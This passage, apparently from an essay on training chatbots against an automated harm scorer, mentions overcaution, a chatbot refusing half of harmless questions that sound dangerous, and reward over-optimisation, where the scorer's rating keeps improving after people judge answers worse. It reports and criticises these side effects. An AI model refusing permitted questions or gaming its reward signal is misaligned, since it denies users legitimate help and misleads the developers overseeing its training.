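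The reply is less convincing about side effects. Real harm can fall overall while a chatbot gets worse at writing about gay people, or refuses half of the harmless questions that sound dangerous. These side effects can hurt people whom the harm score leaves out.

The scorer's rating is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training, because under over-optimisation it keeps improving even after people start to judge the answers as worse. A developer can train against a flawed scorer and still stop in time, but only by having people label new answers at several points during training and keeping the version from before their ratings start to fall.
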